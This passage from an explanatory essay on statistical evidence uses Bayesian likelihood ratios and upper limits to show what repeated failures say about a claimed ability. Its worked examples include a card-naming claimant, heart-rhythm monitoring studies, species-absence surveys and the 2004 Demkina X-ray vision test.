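Earlier sections assumed the first claim, which is the closest to Austin's view of his putt. On this claim, nothing distinguishes the draws on which the ability works from the others. Her specific ability on any draw is therefore the same as her general ability, a 30% chance of success, and she had that chance even on the draw she got wrong. The failure counts equally against both, and slightly against the rate she stated. A wrong card favours a rate of 10% over one of 30% by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1.

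Real abilities commonly come in spells. Vetter and Jaster mention artists who try for months without producing anything and then have an idea over lunch, and Austin wondered whether "bad form" might count as a reason for missing a putt. If the examiner picks a day without knowing whether it is a good one, the woman with good days has the same overall success rate as the woman whose ability works at random, so one wrong card counts against her general ability by the same amount. That miss is weak evidence that she has no ability, but strong evidence that she can't name cards today. If she does have the ability, the chance that today was a good day was 33% before the draw. She would miss only about one card in ten on a good day, so after a miss that chance falls to 5%. Because the first miss already makes a bad day likely, a second on the same afternoon adds less evidence against her ability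 (worked out in "What repeated failures show, and why their timing matters").

#### Conditions that must hold

Kittle's example of the third kind of claim also involves a pack of cards. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack, but only while he listens to "Philosophy by Numbers" by Orbital. He knows every beat of the song and places the cards in an imaginary palace he has built around it. Mary needs heavy metal, though any track will do. Marty needs classical music. Margot can use any music, but like the others she can't do it in silence.

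Kittle uses the example to argue against judging every ability under normal conditions. Memory competitions usually take place in near silence, so if anything counts as normal for memorising cards, silence does. All four can memorise a pack of cards, but they would fail a test held in silence. He concludes that "able to memorise a pack of cards" doesn't specify a useful ability until we add the circumstances in which to judge whether someone has it.

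A failure in silence is no evidence against Marvin's claim, because he would fail in silence whether or not the claim is true. For the same reason, the likelihood ratio is 1 when a stranger draws the woman's card. That failure does count against the broader claim that she can name a card whoever draws it, which a listener may well have thought she meant. When her sister draws, the test is fair, and a wrong card is evidence of 10 to 1 against the ability as she described it. A wrong card also favours a rate of 30% over the 90% she gave by 7 to 1, so she may have a weaker ability than she thinks.

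Conditions can make a claim easier to satisfy as well as harder to test. Kittle accepts that a mediocre tennis player has a genuine ability to beat a grand-slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill, and points out that some people lack even that. But this is a different ability from being able to beat a champion, and demonstrating it does not demonstrate the other. Similarly, a woman who can name cards only when her sister draws them may have a real ability, but it could be an ability to read her sister's face.

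#### Things that must not get in the way

The fourth claim is about masking. Jaster quotes the philosopher Ann Whittle's example of Sally, who has the ability to sing even though she freezes whenever her aunt is present. Someone who had only seen Sally at family parties with her aunt might reasonably think she couldn't sing. In the card test, the examiner's presence could have the same effect on the person being tested.

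This claim resembles the third, since "only if her aunt is away" is also a condition, but the two are very different to test. Marvin has named one song, and an examiner can play it. A claimant who says her ability works unless something blocks it has to rule out everything that might block it, and she and the examiner may not know what all those things are. The examiner therefore needs to estimate how likely it is that something interfered. If that probability is m, and the ability works on a share r of unblocked attempts, a wrong card has a likelihood ratio of 1 − r(1 − m). With r at 90%, the ratio is 0.10 if interference is impossible, 0.55 if it is as likely as not, and 0.91 if it is 90% likely.

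If she has the ability, something probably blocked it. With an even chance of interference beforehand, the failure raises the probability of interference to 91%, because the ability would rarely have failed otherwise. A believer will probably explain the failure this way, but the explanation assumes that the ability is real. Someone who doesn't assume this should still treat the wrong card as evidence against the ability, with a likelihood ratio of 0.55.

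### What a track record changes

A golfer's miss on an easy putt is much stronger evidence against his ability than the woman's miss on a single card is against hers. Yet he can keep his reputation while she loses some of hers, which seems unfair.

Suppose a good golfer holes 96% of short putts and someone with no skill holes 20%. The good golfer misses 4% of the time and the unskilled one misses 80% of the time, so a miss is evidence against the golfer's skill by 20 to 1. If the woman claims a rate of 30%, the wrong card is evidence against her ability by only 1.43 to 1. If we knew nothing else about either of them, we should doubt the golfer's skill far more than the woman's ability.

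Unlike the untested woman with her wrong card, the golfer has earlier successes to weigh against his miss. Each putt he holes favours skill by 0.96 to 0.20, or 4.8 to 1, so two successes more than make up for one miss. If he has holed 480 of his last 500 short putts, the evidence for his skill is overwhelming, even after counting the 20 misses. One more miss divides the odds by 20, but they remain enormous, and the best estimate of his success rate falls only from 96% to 95.8%.

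Jaster distinguishes an ability from its track record, which is the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded. The ability depends on the proportion of successes across possible situations, most of which will never happen, so the track record is only a guide to it. If the golfer had holed all his putts alone on his own lawn, we would know a good deal about his general ability but much less about how he putts in front of a crowd.

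A track record also helps us judge an excuse. Austin discusses a test that the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith proposed for claims about what someone could have done. Suppose a man read *Persuasion* in bed last night. To show that he could have read *Emma* instead, Nowell-Smith says we should show that he has done similar tasks often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him on this occasion. For example, there had to be a copy of *Emma* in the house. Austin remarks that it is obviously harder to show that nothing prevented him, which is a general negative, than to show that something did.

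When a golfer blames the wind for a missed putt, we already have good reason to think he would normally have holed it, and the wind explains why he didn't. When a previously untested claimant blames the examiner's stare for her failure to name a card, she may be right that the stare would put anyone off. But even if we excuse the failure, nobody has yet seen her name a card.

Her friends may answer that they have seen her do it for years. If somebody at her kitchen table kept a full count and she was right on 300 of 1,000 draws, that record would be remarkable, since guessing would give about 19. A single wrong card in front of an examiner would hardly weaken it. But the friends would need to have recorded the misses as well as the hits, and made sure she couldn't see the cards or pick up a signal. Otherwise f, the chance of being right without the ability, might have been much higher than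 1 in 52 at the kitchen table, perhaps as high as 30%, and then the record would be no evidence of an unusual ability. The golfer doesn't face this problem, because hardly anything other than skill will put a ball in a hole 480 times out of 500.

### A claim with no rate and no conditions

Many claimants say only that they can do it sometimes. Jaster's definition requires a proportion of successes and a set of situations over which to count them, but such a claim specifies neither. This leaves d undefined, so nobody can calculate how much a failure counts against the claim.

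If the woman gives conditions but no rate, the examiner can still be sure that a wrong card counts against her, if only slightly. If she gives no conditions, the examiner can't be sure even of that, because the test may have been the equivalent of testing Marvin in silence. In that case, d was equal to f and the failure was no evidence against her ability.

An observer can guess what she left unspecified. He might think it equally likely that she means her ability works on a random 30% of draws, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70, or only when her sister draws, which gives a ratio of 1 when a stranger draws. Averaging the two gives 0.85. Another observer, who took her to mean that she succeeds nine times in ten with anybody, would use 0.10. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree because they have tested different claims, neither of which she has made.

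She therefore has to state her conditions before the draw, as well as agree on a rate. She might say that she gets about three cards in ten, whoever draws them, as long as she is sober and the room is quiet. The examiner can check both conditions before anyone draws a card.

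## What repeated failures show, and why their timing matters

Suppose the woman agrees to those terms, the examiner draws ten cards instead of one, and she names all ten wrongly. An observer who gave the ability a 10% chance of being real lowered his estimate to 7.2% after a single wrong card. After ten, his estimate could fall to 0.3% or stay above 9%, depending on what he assumes about her success rate and about how the draws affect one another.

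### When everyone agrees on the rate

Draws are independent if the result of one makes no difference to the chances on the next. The likelihood ratios of independent draws multiply. One wrong card has a ratio of 1 − r, so n wrong cards in a row count against the ability by

1 / (1 − r)^n

to 1. At the agreed rate of 30%, ten wrong cards have a ratio of 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.028. They count against the ability by about 35 to 1, and the observer who began at 10% is now at 0.3%.

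Each of the ten misses counts no more than 1.43 to 1 against her. Failures that each matter little can add up to strong evidence, but they add up slowly if the claimed success rate is low. Had she claimed to succeed once in a hundred attempts, ten wrong cards would count only 1.1 to 1 against her, and the examiner would need about 355 of them to reach 35 to 1.

The formula covers only an unbroken run of failures. If she gets one card right and nine wrong, the result favours no ability over a rate of 30% by about 1.5 to 1, though her friends will probably feel that she has proved her point. It favours a rate of 10% over no ability by about 2.4 to 1. That is weak evidence, since someone who is only guessing has an 18% chance of getting at least one card right in ten.

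### When nobody knows the rate

Most claimants never agree to a success rate. The observer then has to assign a probability to each rate the claimant might have and calculate the average probability of ten failures, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose he treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she has the ability, the number of draws on which it works is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so the chance that it works on none of them is 1 in 11. If she doesn't have the ability, that chance is 100%. Ten wrong cards therefore count against the ability by 11 to 1, and lower the observer's probability that she has it from 10% to exactly 1%. In general, n failures count against it by n + 1 to 1, because the average of (1 − r)^n over all rates r is 1/(n + 1).

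This result depends on the observer having assigned some probability, here 90%, to the hypothesis that there is no ability at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same problem in the eighteenth century, but he spread all of his probability evenly over the possible success rates. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that someone who reasons as Laplace did can become very confident that the next attempt will fail, yet still gives zero probability to the general law that every attempt will fail. After ten failures, he thinks there is only an even chance that the next eleven attempts will all fail.

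*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the remedy to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who around 1920 gave the general law a prior probability of its own. The biologist Haldane turned this into a definite rule in 1932. If the law starts at 50%, ten failures raise its probability to 92%, and the chance that the next eleven attempts will also fail is 96%. An observer can conclude that an ability doesn't exist only if they allow for that possibility from the start.

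#### Two effects of the same failure

Wagenmakers and his co-authors note that a run of confirming cases always makes the general law more probable and also shifts the likely rates if the law is false. For the woman, each wrong card lowers the probability that she has the ability, as well as its likely success rate if she does. Before the first draw, the observer who thought all rates equally likely expected a real ability to work half the time. After ten wrong cards, he expects it to work about 8% of the time and thinks there is only a 2% chance that its rate is above 30%.

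Later failures therefore count for less than early ones. The first wrong card counts 2 to 1 against the ability, because a wrong card is unlikely under the versions with high success rates. By the eleventh card those versions have almost no probability left, and the remaining versions would usually fail anyway, so the eleventh wrong card counts only 1.09 to 1.

#### A prior on low rates

An observer might reasonably think that a real ability of this kind would be weak. Statisticians often describe such opinions with beta distributions. One of them, Beta(1, 99), has an average success rate of 1% and puts 95% of its probability on rates below 3%. With this prior, n failures count against the ability by (1 + n/99) to 1, so ten wrong cards count against it by only 1.1 to 1 and leave the observer's probability that it exists at 9.2%.

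It would take much longer runs to change his mind, and cards don't suit long runs because even a guesser would probably name at least one card correctly in 100 draws. In the longer runs in the table, she instead has to name a 20-digit number in a sealed envelope, which nobody will guess. The likelihood ratio of a failure is still 1 − r. Each entry gives the strength of the evidence against the ability, then the posterior probability for an observer who began at 10%.

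| Failures in a row | Rate agreed at 30% | All rates equally likely | Beta(1, 99), mostly below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 to 1; 7.2% | 2 to 1; 5.3% | 1.01 to 1; 9.9% |
| 10 | 35 to 1; 0.3% | 11 to 1; 1.0% | 1.1 to 1; 9.2% |
| 100 | over a quadrillion to 1; practically 0% | 101 to 1; 0.1% | 2 to 1; 5.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 1,001 to 1; 0.01% | 11 to 1; 1.0% |

The people in the last two columns both say they don't know the rate, but one needs about a hundred times as many failures as the other to reach 1%. Which prior should an observer use?

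Treating all rates as equally likely is not neutral. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared several priors that statisticians use to express ignorance about the rate of something that has never yet happened, such as a surgical complication. After ten trials without the event, the value that the rate had a 95% chance of being below ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. These priors also put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which is usually absurd for a rare event. They recommend a prior that reflects what people know.

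People know that the woman, or someone close to her, noticed the ability. If it worked on only 1% of draws, she would name about 29 cards correctly in every 1,000, compared with 19 for someone who was guessing. Nobody would notice that difference without keeping a careful count. The prior for a claim that began with ordinary experience should therefore give substantial weight to rates high enough to notice, and ten failures will then count fairly heavily against the claim. If she says after failing that the ability works only very rarely, her claim may survive, but the experience that made people believe it will no longer support it.

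### An upper limit on the rate

Some people would rather not choose a prior. They can ask instead which rates would make the observed failures surprising. An ability with rate r fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing only failures. A well-known approximation for the limit, the "rule of three", is 3/n. It works because (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn) when r is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%.

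| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for runs of more than 30 patients. A disaster rate of 6% would be compatible with performing an operation 50 times without a disaster, though a surgeon with that record may feel that the operation is safe.

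The calculation involved no prior, so it can't give the probability of any rate, including a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Nor is the limit a best estimate. Winkler and his co-authors describe a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Hardly anyone would have thought the new agent that dangerous before the trial, and the absence of serious reactions in 167 patients is no reason to think so afterward.

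One of the three, James Smith, had a personal reason to care about the difference. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and nobody had yet seen one. If the false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have the disorder. If the rate were at the upper limit given by the rule of three, her chance would be just under 2%. Using a prior based on expert advice, Smith and his colleagues put it at 5.3%. Assuming the higher false-positive rate therefore understated Casey's chance of having the disorder, even though it seems the cautious choice.

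The limit falls as failures accumulate but never reaches zero, because there is always some lower rate that would probably have produced the same record. An ability that works once in 10,000 attempts would fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time, so 1,000 failures are only weak evidence against it. Halving the limit takes twice as many attempts. A rate below 0.3% may be negligible for a card trick, but it may matter when there are millions of attempts, as with a rare behaviour in a widely used AI system ("What a null result on a dangerous capability can justify").

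### Ten failures in one afternoon

All these calculations assume independent draws. Suppose instead that the woman says her ability is on all day on 30% of days, and that she never misses on those days. The examiner picks a day without knowing whether her ability is on.

If she has the ability, she will name ten wrong cards in a row only on an off day, which has a probability of 70%. Ten failures in one day therefore count 1/0.7, or 1.43 to 1, against her ability. A single failure counts just as much, because the first wrong card already shows that the ability, if real, is off that day, and further failures that day add nothing. If she instead names one card on each of ten separate days, she will miss them all only if all ten are off days. The chance of that is 2.8%, so those ten failures count 35 to 1 against her ability.

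| How the examiner spreads ten draws | Evidence against the ability if all ten fail | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on one day | 1.43 to 1 | 7.2% |
| Five on each of two days | 2.0 to 1 | 5.2% |
| Two on each of five days | 5.9 to 1 | 1.8% |
| One on each of ten days | 35 to 1 | 0.3% |

In this example only the number of days matters. An examiner who recorded ten failures in one afternoon and treated them as independent draws would overstate the evidence by a factor of 25. The examiner would also set the upper limit on the rate too low, because ten failures on one day count as one trial, and the 95% upper limit after one failure is a rate of 95%.

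An ability can also fail occasionally during a good spell. For the woman in the previous section, one day in three is good, and she succeeds on 90% of draws on those days. A wrong card on a fresh day counts against her by 1.43 to 1, but a second wrong card the same afternoon counts by only 1.04 to 1. However many she gets wrong that afternoon, together they can't count against her by more than 1.5 to 1, because two days in three are bad.

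If the ability has no spells, the examiner loses no evidence by spreading the draws out, since ten independent failures count 35 to 1 against it whenever they occur. If it does have spells, one failure on each of ten independent days always counts at least as heavily as ten on one day, provided the average success rate is the same. An examiner who doesn't know which kind of ability he is testing should therefore spread the draws out. The gaps need to be longer than the spells, so if the claimant says she sometimes loses the ability for a month, ten consecutive days are too close together.

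The results also depend on each other because her success rate is unknown, and spreading the draws over ten days can't remove that dependence. If her ability is weak, it is weak on all ten days, so each failure makes the next less surprising.

### Heartbeats that come and go

Doctors often have to look for intermittent conditions that are known to exist, such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. In many patients it comes and goes without symptoms. Anticlotting drugs greatly reduce the risk of stroke, but after a stroke doctors need to record the irregular rhythm before prescribing them. Guidelines in the early 2010s suggested at least 24 hours of monitoring to rule out atrial fibrillation.

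Sanna, Diener and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptogenic Stroke and Underlying Atrial Fibrillation*, tested whether longer monitoring would detect more atrial fibrillation. They studied 441 patients aged 40 or over who had recently had an unexplained stroke or brief stroke-like attack, and who had shown no atrial fibrillation during at least 24 hours of monitoring. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive a small monitor under the skin that recorded heart rhythm continuously. The others got ordinary follow-up, with heart tests at their doctors' discretion. Medtronic, which makes the monitor, funded the trial.

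| Time since assignment | Atrial fibrillation found with implanted monitor | Found with ordinary follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 months | 12.4% | 2.0% |
| 36 months | 30.0% | 3.0% |

Doctors also tested the second group, so a complete lack of testing doesn't explain the difference. In the first six months they carried out 88 standard heart tracings and 20 day-long recordings, and found three cases. The 36-month figures are less certain because only 48 patients had completed that visit, and some patients may have developed the condition after the trial began. Even so, a negative result on the first day of monitoring had not ruled out the condition.

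The implanted monitors also showed why short tests did so badly. The typical patient with atrial fibrillation averaged only 4.3 minutes of it a day, or 0.3% of the time, but the typical patient's worst day included 11.2 hours. The episodes came in long spells with long gaps between them, much like the woman's on days, so a doctor who monitored a patient during a gap could watch for many hours and learn little more than in the first hour.

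In *A Comparison of Atrial Fibrillation Monitoring Strategies After Cryptogenic Stroke*, Choe, Passman and colleagues (2015) simulated shorter tests using the monitors' complete records for 168 patients from the trial. A single 24-hour recording would have found 1.3% of the cases, and a 30-day recording 22.8%. These figures are measured values of d. With d at 1.3%, a clear 24-hour recording is very weak evidence against atrial fibrillation, because it is only 1.013 times as likely in a patient without the condition as in one with it.

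A doctor could easily miss how weak this evidence is, because most patients with a clear result really had no atrial fibrillation. Choe and his colleagues put the share at between 82% and 86% for the single tests. But about 82% of all the patients studied had none, so a clear 24-hour recording left a patient about as well informed as no recording.

Diederichsen, Haugan and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rhythm Monitoring Strategies in Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, did the same with a larger group. For more than three years, they used implanted recorders to monitor 590 people with risk factors for stroke, and they collected 20,110 episodes. A 10-second tracing would have detected 1.5% of the people with the condition. One day of monitoring would have detected 11%, far more than Choe's 1.3%, so the same test can have a very different d in different groups. The difference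 is probably partly because Choe's patients had all already had a day of monitoring that found nothing, which would have removed the cases that were easiest to detect.

If each day had an independent 11% chance of detecting atrial fibrillation, three days would detect 30% of cases and thirty days 97%. The measured figures were 15% and 34%. A month without a detection is therefore evidence against atrial fibrillation by about 1.5 to 1, rather than the 33 to 1 it would be if the days were independent.

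Part of the shortfall arises because patients differ in how often they have episodes, which is the problem of the unknown rate. But the timing of episodes matters too. Three separate 24-hour recordings detected more cases than one continuous 72-hour recording. Charitos, Stierle and colleagues (2012), in *A comprehensive evaluation of rhythm monitoring strategies*, found a matching pattern in 647 patients. When two groups spent a similar share of the time in atrial fibrillation, the group whose episodes were more concentrated needed longer or more frequent monitoring for the same chance of detection.

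### How many empty visits show that a snake has gone

Field biologists face the same problem when they want to declare that a species is absent from a site. Kéry (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, calculated how many unsuccessful visits this should take for three European snakes. He made 645 visits to 87 sites over five years, and used the sites where he knew a species lived to estimate the chance of seeing it on one visit. He then found the number of visits after which a snake that was there would have escaped notice less than 5% of the time. This is the upper-limit calculation with the rate known and n unknown:

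n = log 0.05 / log(1 − d)

The chance of seeing a snake depended heavily on how many there were, so he assumed that an unfamiliar site held only a small population.

| Species | Chance of a sighting per visit, small population | Chance per visit, large population | Empty visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asp viper | 23% | 70% | 12 |
| Grass snake | 11% | 25% | 26 |
| Smooth snake | 9% | 56% | 34 |

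If Kéry had assumed large populations of vipers, three visits would have been enough. Surveyors who stop after three may therefore miss small populations, and he suggests that some species are more widespread than people think.

He says twelve empty visits justify assuming "with 95% probability" that there are no vipers. Strictly, the visits are evidence of about 20 to 1 against vipers. If the site is ideal and vipers live all around it, so that the prior is 90%, there is still a 31% chance that vipers are present.

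Other species are much easier to find. Wyngaarden and DeMarche (2026), in *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants*, surveyed 307 rock pools in Georgia for snorkelwort, a rare water plant, visiting each pool two to four times a season for three years. They could count a visit as a miss if an observer saw the plant in that pool on another visit the same season, which let them estimate d. For snorkelwort, d averaged 87%, high enough for two visits to give 95% detection. In their review of 1,427 kinds of plant, the average was 46%, which would require five visits.

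Two visits in one season can fail for the same reason. Snorkelwort survives as dormant seed, so a pool might contain living seed but no visible plant all season. The second visit would then add nothing to the first, however carefully the observer looked, and only a return in another year would help.

Frogs show the dependence more directly. In *Optimising Survey Strategies for the Endangered Romer's Tree Frog (Liuixalus romeri)*, Sung, Fok and colleagues (2026) placed recorders at seven known breeding sites in Hong Kong. Over 21 months, their software detected the frog's call in only 9,722 of 166,836 hours, though it was set to accept only clear calls and missed many others. Detections were most likely on summer evenings. Even after allowing for season, time of day and weather, the odds of detecting a call were about 12 times higher if the software had detected one in the previous hour. If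 a surveyor heard nothing for ten hours on a winter day, those ten null results would therefore be very little evidence that the frog was absent.

Biologists can't always make as many visits as the formula requires. *Optimising Camera Trap Surveys for the Rocky Landform Specialists*, a study of Australian wildlife, recommends surveys long enough for 80% confidence of absence, because 95% would take unreasonably long for most species. Using the lower threshold roughly halves the work, but it reduces the strength of the evidence from an empty survey from 20:1 to 5:1.

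### Measuring d requires known cases

The heart researchers and the biologists could measure how often their tests missed what they were looking for because they had cases in which it was certainly present. In *Evaluating the Use of Environmental DNA as a Method to Determine Occupancy*, biologists in Montana first searched streams at night to confirm where a rare salamander lived, and only then tried out a test for its DNA at those sites.

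Known cases can still mislead if they are easier to detect than the doubtful ones. In *Small population size and possible extirpation of the threatened Malagasy poison frog*, researchers found the frog on 86% of surveys at sites where it was certainly present. They found none at two of its old sites in at least two days of searching, and were at least 97.9% confident that it was gone from there. But if a few frogs remain there, they are probably harder to find than frogs in a healthy population. If the chance of finding them were 30% per survey, two empty surveys would count only 2 to 1 against their presence. Kéry guards against this mistake by assuming that populations are small.

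Nobody can make even an imperfect measurement of this kind for the woman with the cards. An examiner would need a group of people known to be able to name hidden cards some of the time, so that he could count how often they fail and see whether their failures come in spells. If such a group existed, nobody would dispute that the ability is possible. Without one, the examiner has to take r from the woman's own statement or guess it, and he also has to guess whether her failures come in spells.

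The experimenter can at least test whether his procedure would register a success. He could secretly tell an accomplice the right card on three draws in ten and check that his assistants record those answers as hits. If they do, he knows they would notice a correct answer, but he still doesn't know how often a genuine ability would produce one in that room.

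## How the setting and the pass mark decide what a failure shows

In a test with one card, the woman either names it or doesn't. A longer test produces a score, so somebody has to decide in advance what score counts as a pass. In May 2004 a Russian teenager took a test of this kind in New York and scored one below the pass mark. Her examiners announced that she had failed, and a Nobel prizewinner accused them of concealing a success.

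Natasha Demkina, who was 17, said she could see the organs inside people's bodies, and she gave medical readings to paying patients in her home city of Saransk. The Discovery Channel was making a documentary about her and asked the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP), an American sceptics' organisation, to test her. The psychologists Ray Hyman and Richard Wiseman designed the test with Andrew Skolnick, a medical journalist.

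### Seven volunteers and six cards

Seven volunteers stood in a line, wearing ordinary clothes and mirrored sunglasses. Six had a condition that would show on X-ray. Live Science's *Natasha Demkina* lists a missing appendix, a missing section of the oesophagus, surgical staples in the chest, an artificial hip, a missing upper part of the left lung, and a metal plate over a gap in the skull. The seventh had none. Demkina received six cards, each describing one condition, and had to circle the number of the person who had it. She could not approach or speak to the volunteers.

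Demkina, her mother and her agent accepted the rules in advance. According to CSICOP's *Test Design and Procedures for Preliminary Study of Natasha Demkina*, five correct matches would show that her claims deserved more thorough testing. If she made fewer, the examiner would declare that the results were more consistent with guessing and did not support any belief in her abilities. The investigators added that the test was too simple and brief to be definitive.

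Demkina took more than four hours and matched four conditions correctly. According to Skolnick (2005) in *Natasha Demkina*, her most striking mistake was to attribute one man's metal skull plate to another man, whose skull was normal.

### How unlikely four correct matches were

The physicist Brian Josephson (2004), in *Scientists' unethical use of media for propaganda purposes*, objected that the odds against getting four or more right by luck were over 50 to 1. He thought the investigators had hidden a significant result by calling it a failure.

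Published figures differ for the chance of getting four or more labels right by guessing. The simplest calculation assumes that a guesser assigns seven labels at random, one to each volunteer, with "none of these" as the seventh label. There are 5,040 ways to do this. Contributors to a discussion at Museum of Hoaxes' *The Girl With X-Ray Eyes* (2004) checked them all by computer and found 70 with exactly four labels right, 21 with five, none with six (if six are right, so is the seventh) and one with all seven. The chance is therefore 92/5040, or about 1 in 55.

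Hyman's own figure was 0.01899, about 1 in 53. One contributor worked out that he had probably used the Poisson approximation, a shortcut that suits larger groups. Stokes, in a review of *Science Under Siege*, gives the exact chance and also a figure of about 1 in 99, calculated by treating the matches as seven separate guesses. He notes that this second method doesn't really apply, because each volunteer the guesser matches to a card leaves fewer for the next one. The statistician Keith Rennolls, in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, put the chance at 1 in 78, which agrees with neither method. All these figures support Josephson's point that guessing would seldom produce such a score.

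Wiseman defended the pass mark in *Scientists fail to see eye to eye over girl's 'X-ray vision'* (Baty, 2004). He agreed that it was stricter than psychology's usual 1 in 20 standard, but said the investigators were asking the girl to "jump high" because her claim, if true, would be a huge challenge to science. He also saw nothing wrong with the target, since she had agreed to it beforehand.

### What a higher pass mark does

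With a pass mark of five, a guesser passes only 22 times in 5,040, or about 1 in 229. But a high mark also makes someone with a real but imperfect ability more likely to fail. The table shows both effects for someone who correctly judges half of the people she examines. Here and below, the figures for a real ability are calculated as if her seven matches were independent.

| Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes (f) | Chance that a 50% ability passes (d) | A pass favours the ability by | A failure counts against it by |
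|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1% | 77% | 9.6 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 50% | 27 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 23% | 52 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Raising the pass mark makes a pass stronger evidence for the ability and a failure weaker evidence against it. At the mark the investigators chose, someone who could see inside half of the volunteers would fail 77% of the time. Her failure would be weaker evidence against her than one wrong card is against a woman who claims to name three cards in ten.

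Rennolls called the experiment "woefully inadequate" for this reason. He pointed out that even with a pass mark of four, it had only a 50% chance of detecting a true success rate of one half. He calculated that the investigators needed at least 21 volunteers to raise that chance to 90%. With seven, they had a 90% chance of detecting an ability only if it was right at least about 72% of the time.

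Neither of Wiseman's replies answers this criticism. If X-ray vision is very improbable, the prior should reflect that. A sceptic who gives it 1 chance in 10,000 can accept evidence of 20 to 1 in its favour and still put its probability at only about 1 in 500. Demkina's agreement was a good reason not to offer her further tests, but it could not change how probable her score was under each hypothesis.

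### Which claim the score refutes

If readers are told only that she scored below five, they can't tell whether she got four matches right or none. The difference matters because guessing produces no matches or one match about 74% of the time, but exactly four only 1.4% of the time. The middle column of the next table shows how probable her score of four was for people with different success rates.

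| True success rate | Exactly four of seven matches | Exactly four of six cards |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing only | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 95% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Four matches out of seven favour a 50% ability over guessing by about 20 to 1. They favour guessing over a 95% ability by about 4 to 1, because someone with that ability would hardly ever make three mistakes. An observer who heard only that she had failed would get both comparisons badly wrong. He would take the failure to favour guessing over the 50% ability by 1.3 to 1, and over the 95% ability by about 265 to 1.

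She marked only six cards, though both sides argued as if she had made seven matches. The seventh match just records whom she left over. A guesser who uses each volunteer no more than once gets at least four of the six cards right 52 times in 5,040, or about 1 in 97. As the last column shows, counting only the six cards, her score favours a 50% ability over guessing by 26 to 1, and even a 95% ability over guessing by 3.4 to 1. The figure of 4 to 1 against the 95% ability therefore depends on counting the leftover volunteer as a separate mistake. Her score fits a 50% ability much better than a 95% one on either count, by 77 to 1 with seven matches and by about 8 to 1 with six cards.

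The rules set a pass mark but didn't record what success rate Demkina claimed. Skolnick reports that her mother described her readings as 100% accurate, and that Demkina said she could see everything inside a body down to the cells. A single mistake refutes a claim of perfect accuracy, and this mistake was about a large piece of metal in a man's head. Skolnick argues that the test should have been easy for her, since she knew exactly what to look for and where.

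In a letter to the newspaper, Josephson said it would have been fair to report that the test had not definitively confirmed her claims, but not that it had refuted them. The test did refute her claim of perfect accuracy, but he was right about the more modest claim that she sometimes sees what is wrong with people, because her score was more likely if that was true than if she was guessing.

The modest claim gets less support if nobody states a rate. If an observer thinks all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, the probability of four matches out of seven is 1 in 8. The score then favours some ability over guessing by 9 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Gallistel explains in *The Importance of Proving the Null* that, in general, the more widely a hypothesis spreads its probability over possible effects, the better the hypothesis of no effect does in comparison.

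### What she could see with ordinary eyes

All these figures assume that someone without X-ray vision could only guess. But Demkina had four hours to look at the volunteers. The investigators had wanted to put them behind a cloth screen, but she said she could see through the clothes people were wearing and not through a screen. Skolnick admits that the investigators had trouble finding volunteers and accepted several whose appearance suggested their conditions. Stokes suggests that a person missing much of a lung might breathe with more difficulty than the others. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Natasha Demkina*, an account sympathetic to her, Hyman later concluded that she could have picked up clues from how the volunteers looked and acted.

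Another slip made the test easier for a guesser. The man with the metal plate had also lost his appendix and had forgotten to mention it, so the appendix card had two right answers. Demkina chose neither man for that card, but accepting either one raises a guesser's chance of four or more matches from 1 in 55 to about 1 in 41.

An observant person who can identify half of the conditions from age, posture and breathing is just as likely to score four as a person whose X-ray vision works half the time, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1. Her score is good evidence that she was doing more than guessing, but it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. The investigators thought she was reading outward signs, which has a far higher prior probability than X-ray vision.

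Still, the investigators had designed the test themselves, so they had little reason to complain about clues in it. In the Museum of Hoaxes discussion, a contributor wrote that after four hours even a perfect score wouldn't have impressed him, and Skolnick replied that he and his colleagues had seen the problem the same way. Stokes asks why they ran a test that could never have supported her. A failure can be evidence against X-ray vision only if a pass would have been evidence for it. The test did meet that condition for perfect X-ray vision, because someone who had it would pass almost every time and an observant person only sometimes. A low score therefore counts against perfect vision. To learn anything about a weaker ability, the investigators would have needed volunteers who looked alike.

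### How the setting changes the chance of passing

Demkina's supporters also blamed the setting. Psi Encyclopedia says she was jet-lagged and under stress. According to AuntMinnie's *'X-ray vision' teen laments session with debunkers*, she told the Russian newspaper *Pravda* that she had to examine the patients together instead of separately. Josephson added that she had previously struggled with some of the conditions.

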